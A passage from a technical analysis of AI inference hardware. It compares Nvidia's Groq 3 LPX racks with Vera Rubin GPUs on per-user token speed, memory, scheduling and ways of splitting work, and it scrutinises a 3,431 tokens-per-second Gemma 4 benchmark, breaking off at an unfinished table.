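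### Splitting a model over more GPUs

If one GPU takes 1.6 milliseconds to read the weights, eight GPUs could each read an eighth of them in 0.2 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism does this by splitting each of a model's calculations across several chips. Each GPU then holds only a partial result, so the GPUs have to exchange and add up their results before the model can continue. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens at least twice in every layer.

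With few users the GPUs have little data to exchange, but each exchange still has a fixed delay. Nvidia calls it first-bit latency. It includes the time needed to choose a link, synchronise the sender and the receiver, and settle conflicts when two chips want the same link. Adding GPUs shortens the reading but lengthens the coordination. Erdil approximates the total for N GPUs at short contexts as

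time per token = layers × all-reduces per layer × hop time × 2(√N − 1) + weight-reading time on one GPU ÷ N

The hop time is how long a message takes to pass from one GPU to the next. Erdil assumes four all-reduces per layer and a hop time of one microsecond, based on earlier hardware. The next table uses these values for the 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with an assumed 60 layers.

| Rubin GPUs | Reading weights | Coordination | Tokens per second for one user |
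|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 ms | 0 | 619 |
| 4 | 0.40 ms | 0.48 ms | 1,132 |
| 16 | 0.10 ms | 1.44 ms | 649 |
| 64 | 0.03 ms | 3.36 ms | 295 |

Four GPUs almost double the speed of one, but each produces less than half as many tokens as a GPU working alone. Sixteen GPUs are hardly faster than one, and 64 are much slower.

The number of GPUs that gives the fastest generation depends on the model and the network. Erdil calculates that, with 16-bit weights on the older H100, a dense 8-billion-parameter model runs fastest on 11 GPUs, at 966 tokens per second, and a 70-billion-parameter one on 26, at 234 tokens per second. A larger model gains more from being split across GPUs because it has more weights to read.

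Taneja and colleagues measured how quickly the returns diminish. Their Llama model took 2.73 milliseconds per token (366 tokens per second) on one H200 and 1.43 milliseconds (699 tokens per second) on eight, so eight times the hardware gave 1.9 times the speed. All-reduces took up 30 percent of the time on the eight GPUs. GPUs pause before and after the exchange in an all-reduce to make sure that all the others are ready, and these pauses took up 32 to 62 percent of the all-reduce time.

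Davies and colleagues are more optimistic than Erdil about large groups of chips. They assume an all-reduce takes 1.5 microseconds even across 128 chips, whereas Erdil assumes the delay grows with the number of GPUs. In their model, Llama 3 405B with contexts of 128,000 tokens runs at 80 tokens per second on eight chips and 743 on 128. Whether GPUs can reach very high speeds on large models therefore depends heavily on how quickly they coordinate. Even with such fast coordination, no system in the study with HBM of that generation reached 1,000 tokens per second on the largest models.

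Nvidia's Rubin GPUs reduce this delay by counting writes to find out whether data has arrived, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Earlier GPUs repeatedly checked a flag, which was slower. LPX goes further by scheduling every transfer before the work begins.

### The curve of throughput against speed

Each combination of batch size and number of GPUs gives one per-user speed and one throughput. Benchmarkers plot speed on the horizontal axis and throughput per watt, or per megawatt, on the vertical axis, then join the best points into a curve. Large batches are at the top left, where the machine produces many tokens but each user receives them slowly. The curve falls towards the right as batches shrink. AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, produces such curves by varying how many sessions run at once.

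Near the maximum per-user speed, a small slowdown can greatly increase throughput. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, Davies and colleagues calculate that cutting per-user speed by 7 percent, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, would raise throughput per watt nearly 30-fold. The gain is smaller for larger models and longer contexts. Operators have good reason to stop short of the maximum speed, so the trade-off at that extreme is a poor guide to what they would sell.

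It also matters which end of the curve a published figure comes from. In 2025 Nvidia advertised that its B200 GPU could run OpenAI's gpt-oss model at 60,000 tokens per second per GPU and at 1,000 tokens per second per user, but the GPU did not reach both speeds at once.

At Hot Chips, Nvidia showed how LPUs would change the curve for Vera Rubin. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the GPUs produce many tokens at low per-user speeds, but their output drops quickly as the speed rises. Moving part of decode to LPUs extends the curve to the right, by up to five times at the fast end. Moving more work to the LPUs delivers each user's tokens faster but lowers total efficiency. GPUs alone are still better for buyers who want as many tokens as possible and can wait for them.

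LPX therefore gives operators access to speeds that GPUs cannot reach, but with lower total output. The trade-off between speed and throughput remains, although Nvidia's wording in August suggested that LPX removed it. Davies and colleagues had similarly found that chips that keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that LPUs use, were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives at low per-user speeds.

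The fivefold figure comes from Nvidia, and no outside tester has confirmed it. The curve for the combined racks in Nvidia's technical post of 24 August is a projection for a hypothetical model, a version of gpt-oss scaled up to two trillion parameters.

### How much faster GPUs are getting

The bound of 619 tokens per second assumes one token per step, but a GPU can produce more with speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The GPU reads the large model's weights only once for the whole group, and the checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused. Patel and colleagues say this usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per step, which would raise the bound to between 930 and 1,240 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent on drafting.

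Multi-token prediction works much the same way, but extra layers of the large model propose the tokens. Nvidia used it in an industry benchmark to propose up to three extra tokens per step. Both techniques help most with small batches, because large batches leave less of the processor idle. They therefore raise the fast end of the curve, where Nvidia wants to sell LPX.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, provides some of the best public measurements. Its developers ran DeepSeek V3.2 for a single user on eight B300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin. The model generated 125 tokens per second without multi-token prediction and 234 with one additional token per step. This is close to what the mechanism predicts: the model accepted about 90 percent of the proposals, so each step yielded about 1.9 tokens, and 1.9 × 125 is 238. With up to three proposed tokens, and prefill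 on separate GPUs, the speed reached 262.

Better software also reduces the overhead between calculations. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which takes time to start. DeepSeek V3.2 originally needed about 33 kernels per layer. Merging many of them raised its speed on four GB200 GPUs from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens per second. *MegaOps* (2026) combines kernels more thoroughly and averaged 1.27 times vLLM's decode throughput on H100s with short contexts. The gain was smaller for larger models, which spend a greater share of their time calculating. Taneja and colleagues removed some of the waiting from all-reduces, which made their Llama model 18.6 percent faster and the large Qwen model 13.1 percent faster.

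New hardware also raises the speed each user gets. In August, Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks reached about 215 tokens per second per user on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Vera Rubin reached roughly 280 tokens per second per user without LPUs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, while the previous generation stayed below 180, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*.

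| Model | GPUs | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 8 Blackwell Ultra | 163 |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 rack | about 215 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 B300 | 262 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Vera Rubin rack | about 280 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4 Blackwell Ultra | 326, with an artificially perfect draft model |

The Qwen, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax figures come from vLLM's developers, who tested one request at a time. The other two come from Nvidia's runs of AgentX, whose sessions have much longer contexts. The MiniMax result is an upper bound, since no real draft model is right every time.

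Nvidia also said that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user, a result that SemiAnalysis had yet to review. The gap is so large partly because 160 is near the GB300 rack's top speed, where its throughput is very low. In an earlier test of DeepSeek R1 at a matched per-user speed, CoreWeave found that Vera Rubin had a tenfold advantage over GB200. Speeds that were barely possible on one generation of GPUs become affordable on the next, so the speed considered too fast for GPUs keeps rising.

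For small models, the remaining gap between GPUs and LPX may be modest. Four Rubin GPUs running the 31-billion-parameter model could in theory reach about 2,260 tokens per second at two tokens per step, compared with 3,431 for LPX in its test. A real GPU system would be slower, especially with a long context.

The gap is wider for large models. Five times Vera Rubin's 280 tokens per second would be 1,400, close to the 1,500 that Nvidia named in March as its target. LPUs can also use speculative decoding, so that technique alone will not close the gap.

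A developer may still notice less of a difference than these numbers suggest. The illustrative coding task from the previous section took 44 minutes at 60 tokens per second. It would take 23 minutes at 280 and 18 at 1,500, so GPUs alone could provide about four-fifths of the time saved. With five times as much reasoning, the task would take 156, 46 and 22 minutes at those speeds. LPX would then cut the wait by about half compared with GPUs alone, and the operator would have to decide whether that is worth the lost throughput.

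## How Groq 3 LPX generates tokens quickly with a long context

The LPU reduces the two delays that slow GPUs during decode, which are reading the weights and coordinating with other chips. Each chip keeps its share of the weights in SRAM. A compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the chips, schedules in advance exactly when each chip will calculate and send its results.

Nvidia's third premise is that this design generates tokens very quickly for each user, even with long contexts. This is well supported for a model small enough to fit on one rack. The evidence is much weaker for models with trillions of parameters, for which Nvidia proposes to divide the work between LPX and GPUs.

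### A small amount of very fast memory

Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. A Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory but only about an eighth of the bandwidth. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) records that Nvidia lowered the GPU's specified bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in September, which widened the bandwidth gap. An LPU can read all of its memory in 3.3 microseconds, while the GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its own.

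SRAM takes up a lot of space on a chip, which limits how much of it an LPU can have and leaves little room for arithmetic units.

| | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | about 40 PB/s | about 1.4 PB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 315 quadrillion | 1,260 quadrillion |
| Bandwidth between the rack's processors | 640 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

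The LPX rack has 28 times the memory bandwidth of the GPU rack but less than a hundredth of the capacity. It also has 12 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary kind of computer memory, which is far slower than SRAM or HBM.

In March Nvidia showed a rack of 32 trays with eight LPUs each. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reported that the production tray has 16 LPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, each LPU links directly to the 15 others in its tray and to one LPU in each of the 15 other trays, so data needs very few hops to cross the rack.

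### What limits the speed

At 8 bits per parameter, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model from the speed test takes up 31 gigabytes, enough to fill the SRAM of 62 LPUs. How quickly the chips can read those weights for one user depends on how the compiler divides the model. It can give each chip different layers, so that a token's data moves from chip to chip and only one chip works on the token at a time. With tensor parallelism, it instead splits each layer across several chips, which read their parts simultaneously.

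The table gives the speed limit that memory bandwidth alone would set, ignoring the KV cache.

| LPUs working on each layer together | Time to read all the weights | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 µs | 4,800 tokens per second |
| 4 | 52 µs | 19,000 |
| 16 | 13 µs | 77,000 |
| 64 | 3.2 µs | 310,000 |
| 256 | 0.8 µs | 1,240,000 |

The limit in every row is higher than the 3,431 tokens per second that LPX reached. At that speed, each token took 0.29 milliseconds on average. Even with modest tensor parallelism, reading memory would take only a small part of that time.

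*TokenSimV3* (2026), which describes a simulator for AI hardware, simulates one decode step of the same model on an LPX rack to estimate what takes up the rest of the time.

| Part of the step | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, including reading SRAM | 45.6 µs | 14.6% |
| Transitions from one operation to the next | 205.2 µs | 65.8% |
| Starting exchanges between chips | 61.0 µs | 19.6% |

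In this simulation, fixed delays take up 85 percent of the step. The delay between chips is substantial, but the pauses between operations, such as between one matrix multiplication and the next, take more than three times as long. Infinitely fast memory and arithmetic would shorten the step by less than 15 percent. By the formula for GPUs in the previous section, four Rubin GPUs would take 480 microseconds per token just to coordinate, which is longer than the whole LPX step.

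The simulator's developers had no detailed timings from inside the chip and checked their result against only two measured speeds, so the exact split is uncertain. They also appear to assume that each step produces one token. Nvidia ran its own coding benchmark on LPX and reported a median of 4,767 tokens per second, with a fifth of the tasks above 5,500. The speed would vary less between tasks if every step took the same time and produced one token. This suggests that LPX was using speculative decoding, which generates predictable text faster because the large model accepts more of the proposed tokens. If so, a real step takes longer than 0.29 milliseconds and the fixed delays are larger than in the simulation.

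### A schedule fixed to the clock cycle

While a program runs, an ordinary processor looks for data in a cache, a small store of recently used values, and has to wait if the data is not there. When two parts of the chip need the same memory or link at once, the hardware selects which goes first. These waits vary, so the program needs checkpoints where one part of the work stops until another has finished.

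Groq removed the caches and the hardware that makes these decisions. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026), the LPU has separate units for storing data, multiplying matrices, doing simpler arithmetic and rearranging values. Data moves across the chip by exactly one position per clock cycle, so the compiler can count positions to calculate when any value will reach any unit.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, write this as an equation that must hold whenever one unit passes a result to another:

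start of the first operation + its duration + 1 + distance = start of the second operation + delay before it reads its input

All the terms are in clock cycles. Suppose the chip has to add two numbers at cycle 20, the adder reads its inputs immediately, and loading a number from memory takes 5 cycles. If one number is four positions from the adder, the compiler has to start loading it at cycle 20 − 5 − 1 − 4 = 10. If the other is three positions away, its load has to start at cycle 11. Both numbers then reach the adder at cycle 20.

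The compiler also schedules transfers between chips, choosing the link and clock cycle for each one in advance, so the messages carry no addresses. A chip sends data as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it as soon as it arrives. This shortens the first-bit latency that slows tensor parallelism on GPUs.

This requires all 256 chips to keep the same time, but each has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. LPX corrects the drift in hardware and periodically resynchronises the chips in software, as Nvidia explained in May. Each LPU can also relay data for others, and the compiler plans those relays too.

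Because its workload is predictable, LPX can request electrical current shortly before the chips need it, which reduces sudden drops in voltage by 60 percent, according to ServeTheHome.

The drawback is that the compiler must time every operation correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, the hardware does not detect timing errors, so if a value arrives one cycle late, the chip calculates with the wrong data. Finding a good schedule is also hard. Groq's engineers first got Llama 2 70B running at 100 tokens per second on an earlier LPU system, then spent three months tuning the schedule to reach 300 on the same hardware. In simulations of a similar chip, Yang and colleagues made ten small programs 1.4 times as fast on average by choosing the location and timing of each operation together, instead of fixing the locations first. But their software could not find a schedule for a matrix multiplication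 of 32 blocks without hints from a programmer.

Nvidia's compiler may be much better than these examples suggest. Still, a cloud company probably cannot offer a new model at full speed on the day it is released unless Nvidia has prepared it in advance. This may be one reason Nebius plans to start with only some of its models.

### Sending results before the calculation ends

The compiler also hides some of the transfer time by having chips send results in small pieces. LPUs calculate, store and send data in vectors of 320 bytes. In a matrix multiplication, each column of the output is a separate calculation, so a chip can finish 320 columns and send them while it works on the next 320.

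A chip might have to produce 3,200 one-byte values for its neighbours, with each group of 320 taking 10 clock cycles to calculate and 10 to send. If the chip calculates everything before sending anything, it needs 100 cycles for each step, or 200 in total. If it sends each group while it calculates the next, the last group is ready after 100 cycles and arrives 10 cycles later, so the total is 110 cycles.

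GPUs also overlap calculation and communication, but usually in larger pieces. This works well with large batches because each operation produces a lot of data. With one user, an operation produces so little data that it may be nearly over by the time a GPU has a large piece to send. LPX's small pieces therefore help most at the fast end of the curve, where a machine serves few users.

### Why a long context costs little speed

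With a longer context, the chips must read a larger KV cache for each token. One Rubin GPU needs 417 microseconds to read the hypothetical 8-gigabyte cache from the previous section, which is more than LPX takes to generate a whole token. If 16 LPUs work together on each layer, they can read their shares of the cache in a total of 3.3 microseconds, or about 1 percent of the time per token. The extra reading adds little time compared with the fixed delays, which do not depend on the length of the context.

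The measurements fit this explanation. Artificial Analysis recorded a median of 3,382 tokens per second with a context of 10,000 tokens and 3,431 with 100,000. The longer context was slightly faster, so the difference probably comes from something other than context length, such as the text the model generated. In *TokenSimV3*, the same increase in context lengthens the step by 3.2 percent, from 312 to 322 microseconds. At that rate, a step with 400,000 tokens would be about 10 percent longer than one with 100,000. So Nvidia's expectation that the speed will hold for contexts several times as long is reasonable for this model.

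Gemma 4 is an easy case, though, because only one in six of its layers uses full attention, which reads the entire context. The others use less demanding forms. If every layer used full attention and added as much time as each current full-attention layer does, going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would lengthen the simulated step by about 19 percent, which is still modest.

The larger problem is that the rack has room for few caches. The weights leave 97 of its 128 gigabytes free, enough for 12 caches of 8 gigabytes each. By the same calculation, a single Rubin GPU has room for 32, and a rack of them for about 2,300. Total output also appears to limit the number of simultaneous users. According to an Nvidia figure that ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips, a whole LPX rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second with this model, enough for about three users at the speed in the test.

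The rack's DDR5 can also hold caches. This would suit an agent that is waiting for a test suite to finish, since the model does not need the agent's cache during that time. But if LPX had to read a cache from DDR5 for every token, it would lose much of the advantage of SRAM.

### How many racks a large model needs

A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. One LPX rack holds 128 gigabytes, so the weights would need 16 racks, or 4,096 LPUs, and the KV caches would need additional racks. The same weights would take up about a tenth of the HBM in one Vera Rubin rack.

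Moving attention to GPUs barely reduces this number. StorageReview calculated that feed-forward layers make up 95 to 99 percent of the size of seven large open mixture-of-experts models. The next table converts StorageReview's parameter counts for six of these models into racks, assuming 8 bits per parameter and that the racks store nothing else.

| Model | Feed-forward parameters | LPX racks needed |
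|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 115 billion | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 227 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 6 |
| GLM 5 | 738 billion | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.02 trillion | 8 |

StorageReview estimated that DeepSeek R1 needs roughly five racks, but its weights take up 669 gigabytes, slightly more than five racks can hold. Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve the memory and the number of racks needed. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to add its own 4-bit number format in a later version of the chip.

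Bandwidth between racks is much lower than bandwidth within them. In the production design that Patel and colleagues describe, only 4 of each LPU's 96 links lead to other racks. This would be a severe limit if chips in different racks had to work on the same layer. It matters less if each rack holds consecutive layers, because a token's data then crosses from one rack to the next only once. But with a single user, 15 of the 16 racks would be idle at any moment. To keep them all busy, an operator would have to process tokens for at least 16 users at the same time.

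### Three ways of sharing the work with GPUs

Nvidia proposes three ways to combine LPX with Vera Rubin NVL72. They differ greatly in how often the two kinds of rack have to communicate.

| Arrangement | Work on the GPUs | Work on LPX | What crosses the network | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode on separate racks | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache | Once per turn |
| Attention and feed-forward layers on separate racks | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, in both directions | Up to once per layer for every token |
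| Draft model on LPX | The large model | A small draft model | Proposed tokens and corrections | Once per group of proposed tokens |

**Prefill on GPUs, decode on LPX.** The GPUs read the input, compute the KV cache and send it to LPX, which then generates the whole reply by itself. This arrangement interferes least with LPX's fixed schedule. An 8-gigabyte cache would take 160 milliseconds to cross one of the 400-gigabit Ethernet connections on the front of the LPX trays, or 10 milliseconds if the system could spread it evenly over 16 of them. LPX could generate about 550 tokens in 160 milliseconds, so a slow transfer would noticeably delay short replies.

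Later turns need much less data if LPX keeps the earlier part of the cache. If the 8 gigabytes represent 100,000 tokens, a tool result of 2,000 tokens adds 160 megabytes. However, the cache then takes up scarce SRAM while the agent's tools run. Moving it to DDR5 frees that space, but LPX then has to load it again. The arrangement suits models like Gemma 4 31B, which leave room on one rack for several users' caches. Operators can run larger models if they use several racks for the weights.

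**Attention on GPUs, feed-forward networks on LPX.** Nvidia's main proposal for the largest models is to split every decode step between GPUs and LPX. In each layer, a GPU reads the user's KV cache and computes attention. It sends the result to LPX, which runs the feed-forward network (FFN) and returns the output so the GPU can start the next layer. Engineers call this attention-FFN disaggregation. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the work between the GPUs and LPX.

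The division suits both machines. GPUs have plenty of memory for the KV cache, which grows with the context. The feed-forward weights on the LPX racks stay the same size at any context length, so the operator knows in advance how many racks a model requires.

For each token in each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers, the GPU has to send only 7,168 values, or about 7 kilobytes at 8 bits. The number of exchanges is the harder problem, because the model cannot start the next layer until the result comes back. To reach the 1,500 tokens per second that Nvidia named as its target in March, at one token per step, the system would have to finish each layer in 11 microseconds, including attention, the trip to LPX, the feed-forward calculation and the trip back. If the two trips together took 5 microseconds, they would use nearly half of that time.

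Newer model designs reduce the number of exchanges. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) proposes keeping only the full-attention layers on the GPUs and running all the others entirely on the SRAM chips. For Gemma 4, data would then cross the network at every sixth layer instead of every layer. Nvidia seems to plan something similar, since its August post gives the frequency as "once per full-attention layer". In Qwen3.5 397B, 15 of the 60 layers use full attention, so the system would have 44 microseconds per exchange at 1,500 tokens per second. DeepSeek R1 would benefit much less because all its layers use full attention.

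Some of the best measurements of this kind of split come from systems that use only GPUs. *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided three mixture-of-experts models between GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack, with some four-GPU servers handling attention and one running the experts. Total throughput per GPU was 0.99 to 1.17 times that of a carefully tuned vLLM set-up on the same hardware, in which every GPU handled both attention and experts.

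Fu and colleagues explain the result with a short formula, in which r is the number of attention servers for each expert server:

speed-up = gain from larger batches × gain from overlapping the work × r ÷ (r + 1)

The last factor reduces the speed-up, since the expert server holds no users' caches and serves no requests of its own. For Qwen3 235B with contexts of 16,000 tokens, the two gains together gave a speed-up of 1.28. With 11 attention servers per expert server, the last factor was 11 ÷ 12, which reduced the speed-up to 1.17. MiniMax M2.5 gained almost nothing because its experts are lighter, which left less work to overlap.

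If LPX ran the experts, the GPUs would no longer spend time on them. Fu and colleagues calculate that throughput per GPU could then be up to 1.39 times as high as with ordinary serving, or 1.7 times with speculative decoding. If the experts took no time, the maximum would be 2.48 times.

These figures do not include the LPX racks. In the experiment, the experts of Qwen3 235B fit on one four-GPU server. They would need two LPX racks, although those racks could probably serve many more GPUs. The experiment also used large batches, with steps of around 30 milliseconds, so each user received only about 33 tokens per second without speculative decoding. It therefore provides little evidence about speeds of 1,000 or more tokens per second per user, where Nvidia expects LPX to be most useful.

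In speculative decoding, LPX can run a draft model that proposes tokens while the GPUs run the large model that checks them. Each rack keeps its own KV cache, and only token IDs and corrections cross the network, at a few bytes per token. According to Patel and colleagues, draft models and the extra layers for multi-token prediction take up tens of gigabytes, so LPX may need its DDR5 for this work. The large model can be any size because its weights stay on the GPUs.

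The GPUs still limit the speed. Suppose a large model takes 5 milliseconds per step, so it generates 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding. With speculative decoding, a draft model on LPX proposes four tokens at a time, which takes 1.2 milliseconds at the speed in the test. If each check yields three tokens on average, the user receives 486 tokens per second. If LPX also prepared each group while the GPUs checked the previous one, the speed could approach but not exceed 600 tokens per second.

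How much this helps depends on how well the draft model predicts the large model's output. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) simulates a similar division of labour, with small draft models on the proposed Exstill chip and five open models with between 80 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters on GPUs. For a single user, the draft models made decoding up to 6.6 times as fast. This is encouraging for LPX, but it is the best case in a simulation of a different chip that has not yet been built. Multi-token prediction provides some of the same benefit on the GPUs alone, without an additional rack.

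### Work that the compiler cannot plan

The compiler can schedule everything that happens inside LPX, but it cannot predict the exact clock cycle in which a GPU will reply. Nvidia therefore uses FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, as buffers between the two systems. According to Patel and colleagues, the FPGAs convert the LPUs' signals to Ethernet, and the data then passes through a network switch to the GPUs. Nvidia says on its product page that LPX's connections to the GPU rack "reduce latency to near zero", but even a very short delay adds up when the racks have to exchange data dozens of times for each token.

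Nvidia can keep both machines busy during these delays by dividing the users into small groups. While LPX runs the feed-forward layers for one group, the GPUs compute attention for another. This raises total throughput, but each user's token still has to make every round trip between the GPUs and LPX. With a single user, the machines have no other work to do during the delays.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a different difficulty, because a fixed schedule has to allow for every choice of experts the model might make. In a dense model such as Gemma 4 31B, one schedule works for every token. For a mixture of experts, the compiler could, for example, reserve time for a certain number of tokens per expert, but some of that time would be wasted whenever an expert received fewer tokens, and some tokens would have to wait whenever it received more.

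According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia acknowledged at Hot Chips that LPX has to fit a static schedule to changing work. Patel and colleagues warn that when attention runs on GPUs and the experts run on LPUs, sending tokens to the right experts and collecting the results can become the bottleneck, especially if users want quick replies. The success with Gemma does not show that LPX can avoid this bottleneck, because Gemma is a dense model and has no experts to send tokens to.

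Research on GPUs gives further reason for caution. In *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Baidu analysed running attention and experts on separate servers. On ordinary clusters, adding servers for the experts eventually stopped helping because the network could not deliver tokens to them fast enough. Splitting the work also made the system less tolerant of irregular delays and of uneven workloads among experts. Models with fewer, larger experts did best, but developers have been moving towards many small ones.

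LPX might avoid part of this because it runs the experts much faster than a GPU, and because batches are small at high per-user speeds, so the network has less data to carry. But LPX connects to the GPUs over Ethernet, and Liu and colleagues found the split least promising on that kind of network. Small batches also make the fixed delay of each exchange more important.

### The projection for 2 trillion parameters

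Nvidia has not published a measured speed for any of its three arrangements on a model with trillions of parameters. It projects 35 times the throughput per megawatt of an older GB200 rack on a 2-trillion-parameter model. The projection assumes a context of 400,000 tokens and a speed of 400 tokens per second per user, less than an eighth of the speed in the Gemma test. Nvidia reached about 280 tokens per second per user on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with Vera Rubin GPUs alone, so at 400, LPX would be raising the GPUs' speed by less than half. The GB200 rack is probably close to its top speed at 400 tokens per second per user, which would inflate the ratio.

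The projection may also be out of date. Nvidia published it in March and showed a similar curve in August, both before it reduced the Rubin GPU's specified memory bandwidth by 13 percent. The reduction matters because, in Nvidia's proposed arrangement for such models, the GPUs would have to read every user's 400,000-token cache from that memory.

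## What the 3,400-tokens-per-second test measured

The measured evidence for Nvidia's third premise comes mostly from one test, in which Artificial Analysis sent requests to an LPX system one at a time and recorded how quickly the replies arrived. Nvidia added a coding test. Together, the two tests are good evidence that LPX can give a single user more than 3,000 tokens per second on a fairly small model. The published results don't cover the conditions of ordinary agent use, where agents share machines with other customers, take many turns and often need larger models.

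### One model, one request at a time

Both tests used Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google DeepMind released in April 2026.

| Test | Who ran it | Input | Median output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | Artificial Analysis | 100,000 tokens | 3,431 tokens per second |
| Shorter prompt | Artificial Analysis | 10,000 tokens | 3,382 |
| SPEED-Bench coding questions | Nvidia | not stated | 4,767 |

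For the 100,000-token result, Artificial Analysis took the median of 50 requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It sent the requests one at a time, waiting for each to finish, which produces the highest per-user speed the hardware can reach. Nvidia did not publish how slow the slower half of the requests was, which matters because an agent that takes 200 turns will get slow replies too.

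Accounts of the test differ slightly. Tom's Hardware says the system ran through Google Cloud, while Nvidia says it was in Nvidia's own data centre. Both may be partly right, because Artificial Analysis runs its testing software on Google's servers and the requests would have come from there. StorageReview dates the measurement to 21 August, three days before the announcement, and reproduces a chart that gives 3,401 tokens per second instead of 3,431. The difference is less than 1 percent and does not affect the comparisons below.

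In August, Artificial Analysis still counted every model's tokens with one OpenAI tokeniser (a program that splits text into tokens). Gemma uses its own tokeniser, so 3,431 is not exactly the number of tokens the model generated each second.

Some providers gain speed by storing a model's weights at lower precision, which can make its answers worse. Nvidia writes that its own tests and those of Artificial Analysis confirmed "no loss of precision or model quality", but it gives neither the number format nor any accuracy scores. The claim is plausible because LPX didn't need lower precision to fit this model in memory. Even at 16 bits per parameter, Gemma's weights take up 62 gigabytes, about half of the rack's SRAM.

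Nvidia's press release called the result a record. That is true for Gemma 4 31B, since StorageReview reports that Artificial Analysis had measured nothing faster with this model. However, most developers would not choose a model like Gemma for difficult coding work. Cerebras (2026), which also offered Gemma, reported that it scored 29 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, one point below Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025.

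In August, Nvidia promised results for more models, including some with LPX and Vera Rubin working together. By early December it had added two posts to the LPX section of its technical blog, one about power use and the other, judging by its title, about a benchmark result for the GPU rack.

### Whether LPX used speculative decoding

The median speed in Nvidia's coding test was 39 percent higher than in the Artificial Analysis test, with the same model on the same kind of system.

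The variation between the coding tasks already suggested speculative decoding, which would also explain this gap because ordinary code is easier to predict than varied prose. Artificial Analysis warns that output speed varies with the type of text for this reason, and it switched to more varied prompts in March 2026. Input length is unlikely to explain the gap, because going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens made almost no difference. Differences in how tokens were counted may explain some of it, since Nvidia names the tokeniser only for the Artificial Analysis results.

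Nvidia does not disclose whether it used speculative decoding in either test. If it did, the published speed depends on how predictable the text was as well as on the hardware. At a typical 1.5 to 2 tokens per step, 3,431 tokens per second would require only about 1,700 to 2,300 steps per second. Customers might then get more than the published speed when their agents write routine code, and less when their agents reason about unusual problems.

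Comparing LPX's 3,431 tokens per second with the speed of a GPU that produces one token per step may also mean comparing a system that uses speculative decoding with one that does not.

### Four times as fast as what

The "nearest alternative platform" in Nvidia's claim was almost certainly Cerebras. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), which draws on a report in The Register, gives Cerebras's speed as 882 tokens per second with the same model and the same 100,000-token input. Tom's Hardware gives about 870 for the next-fastest public service, and ServeTheHome also inferred that the unnamed rival was a Cerebras machine. LPX is 3.9 times as fast by either figure, so Nvidia's arithmetic is correct.

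LPX was tested over a private connection with a single user, while its rivals were public services with paying customers. Under Artificial Analysis's rules, the public services it ranks may not send the firm's requests to reserved hardware or process them in smaller batches than ordinary traffic to look faster. Nvidia did not break these rules, since LPX was not a public service and the company said the system was its own. But it compared LPX's speed, obtained under conditions the rules forbid for public services, with speeds obtained under the rules.

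Nobody has published how fast Cerebras's hardware would run Gemma with no other customers using it, but an earlier result suggests how much its speed can vary. In June, Cerebras reported that Artificial Analysis had measured its public service at 1,851 tokens per second with this model, more than twice the speed in Nvidia's comparison.

Cerebras did not state the length of the prompt. Artificial Analysis had used 10,000 tokens as its default since March, so that was probably the length here. If so, LPX's lead at 10,000 tokens was only about 1.8 times. The longer context, heavier traffic, or both may have slowed Cerebras between the two measurements. These numbers fit Nvidia's claim that LPX is strongest with long contexts, but they don't show how much of the fourfold lead comes from the hardware.

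The comparison was also soon out of date. Cerebras had offered Gemma as a preview "for a limited time", and by autumn it was no longer among the 11 providers listed in Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. The fastest provider in that listing, with 10,000-token prompts, was SambaNova, which also makes AI chips.

| Provider | Tokens per second, 10,000-token prompts | LPX's speed as a multiple |
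|---|---|---|
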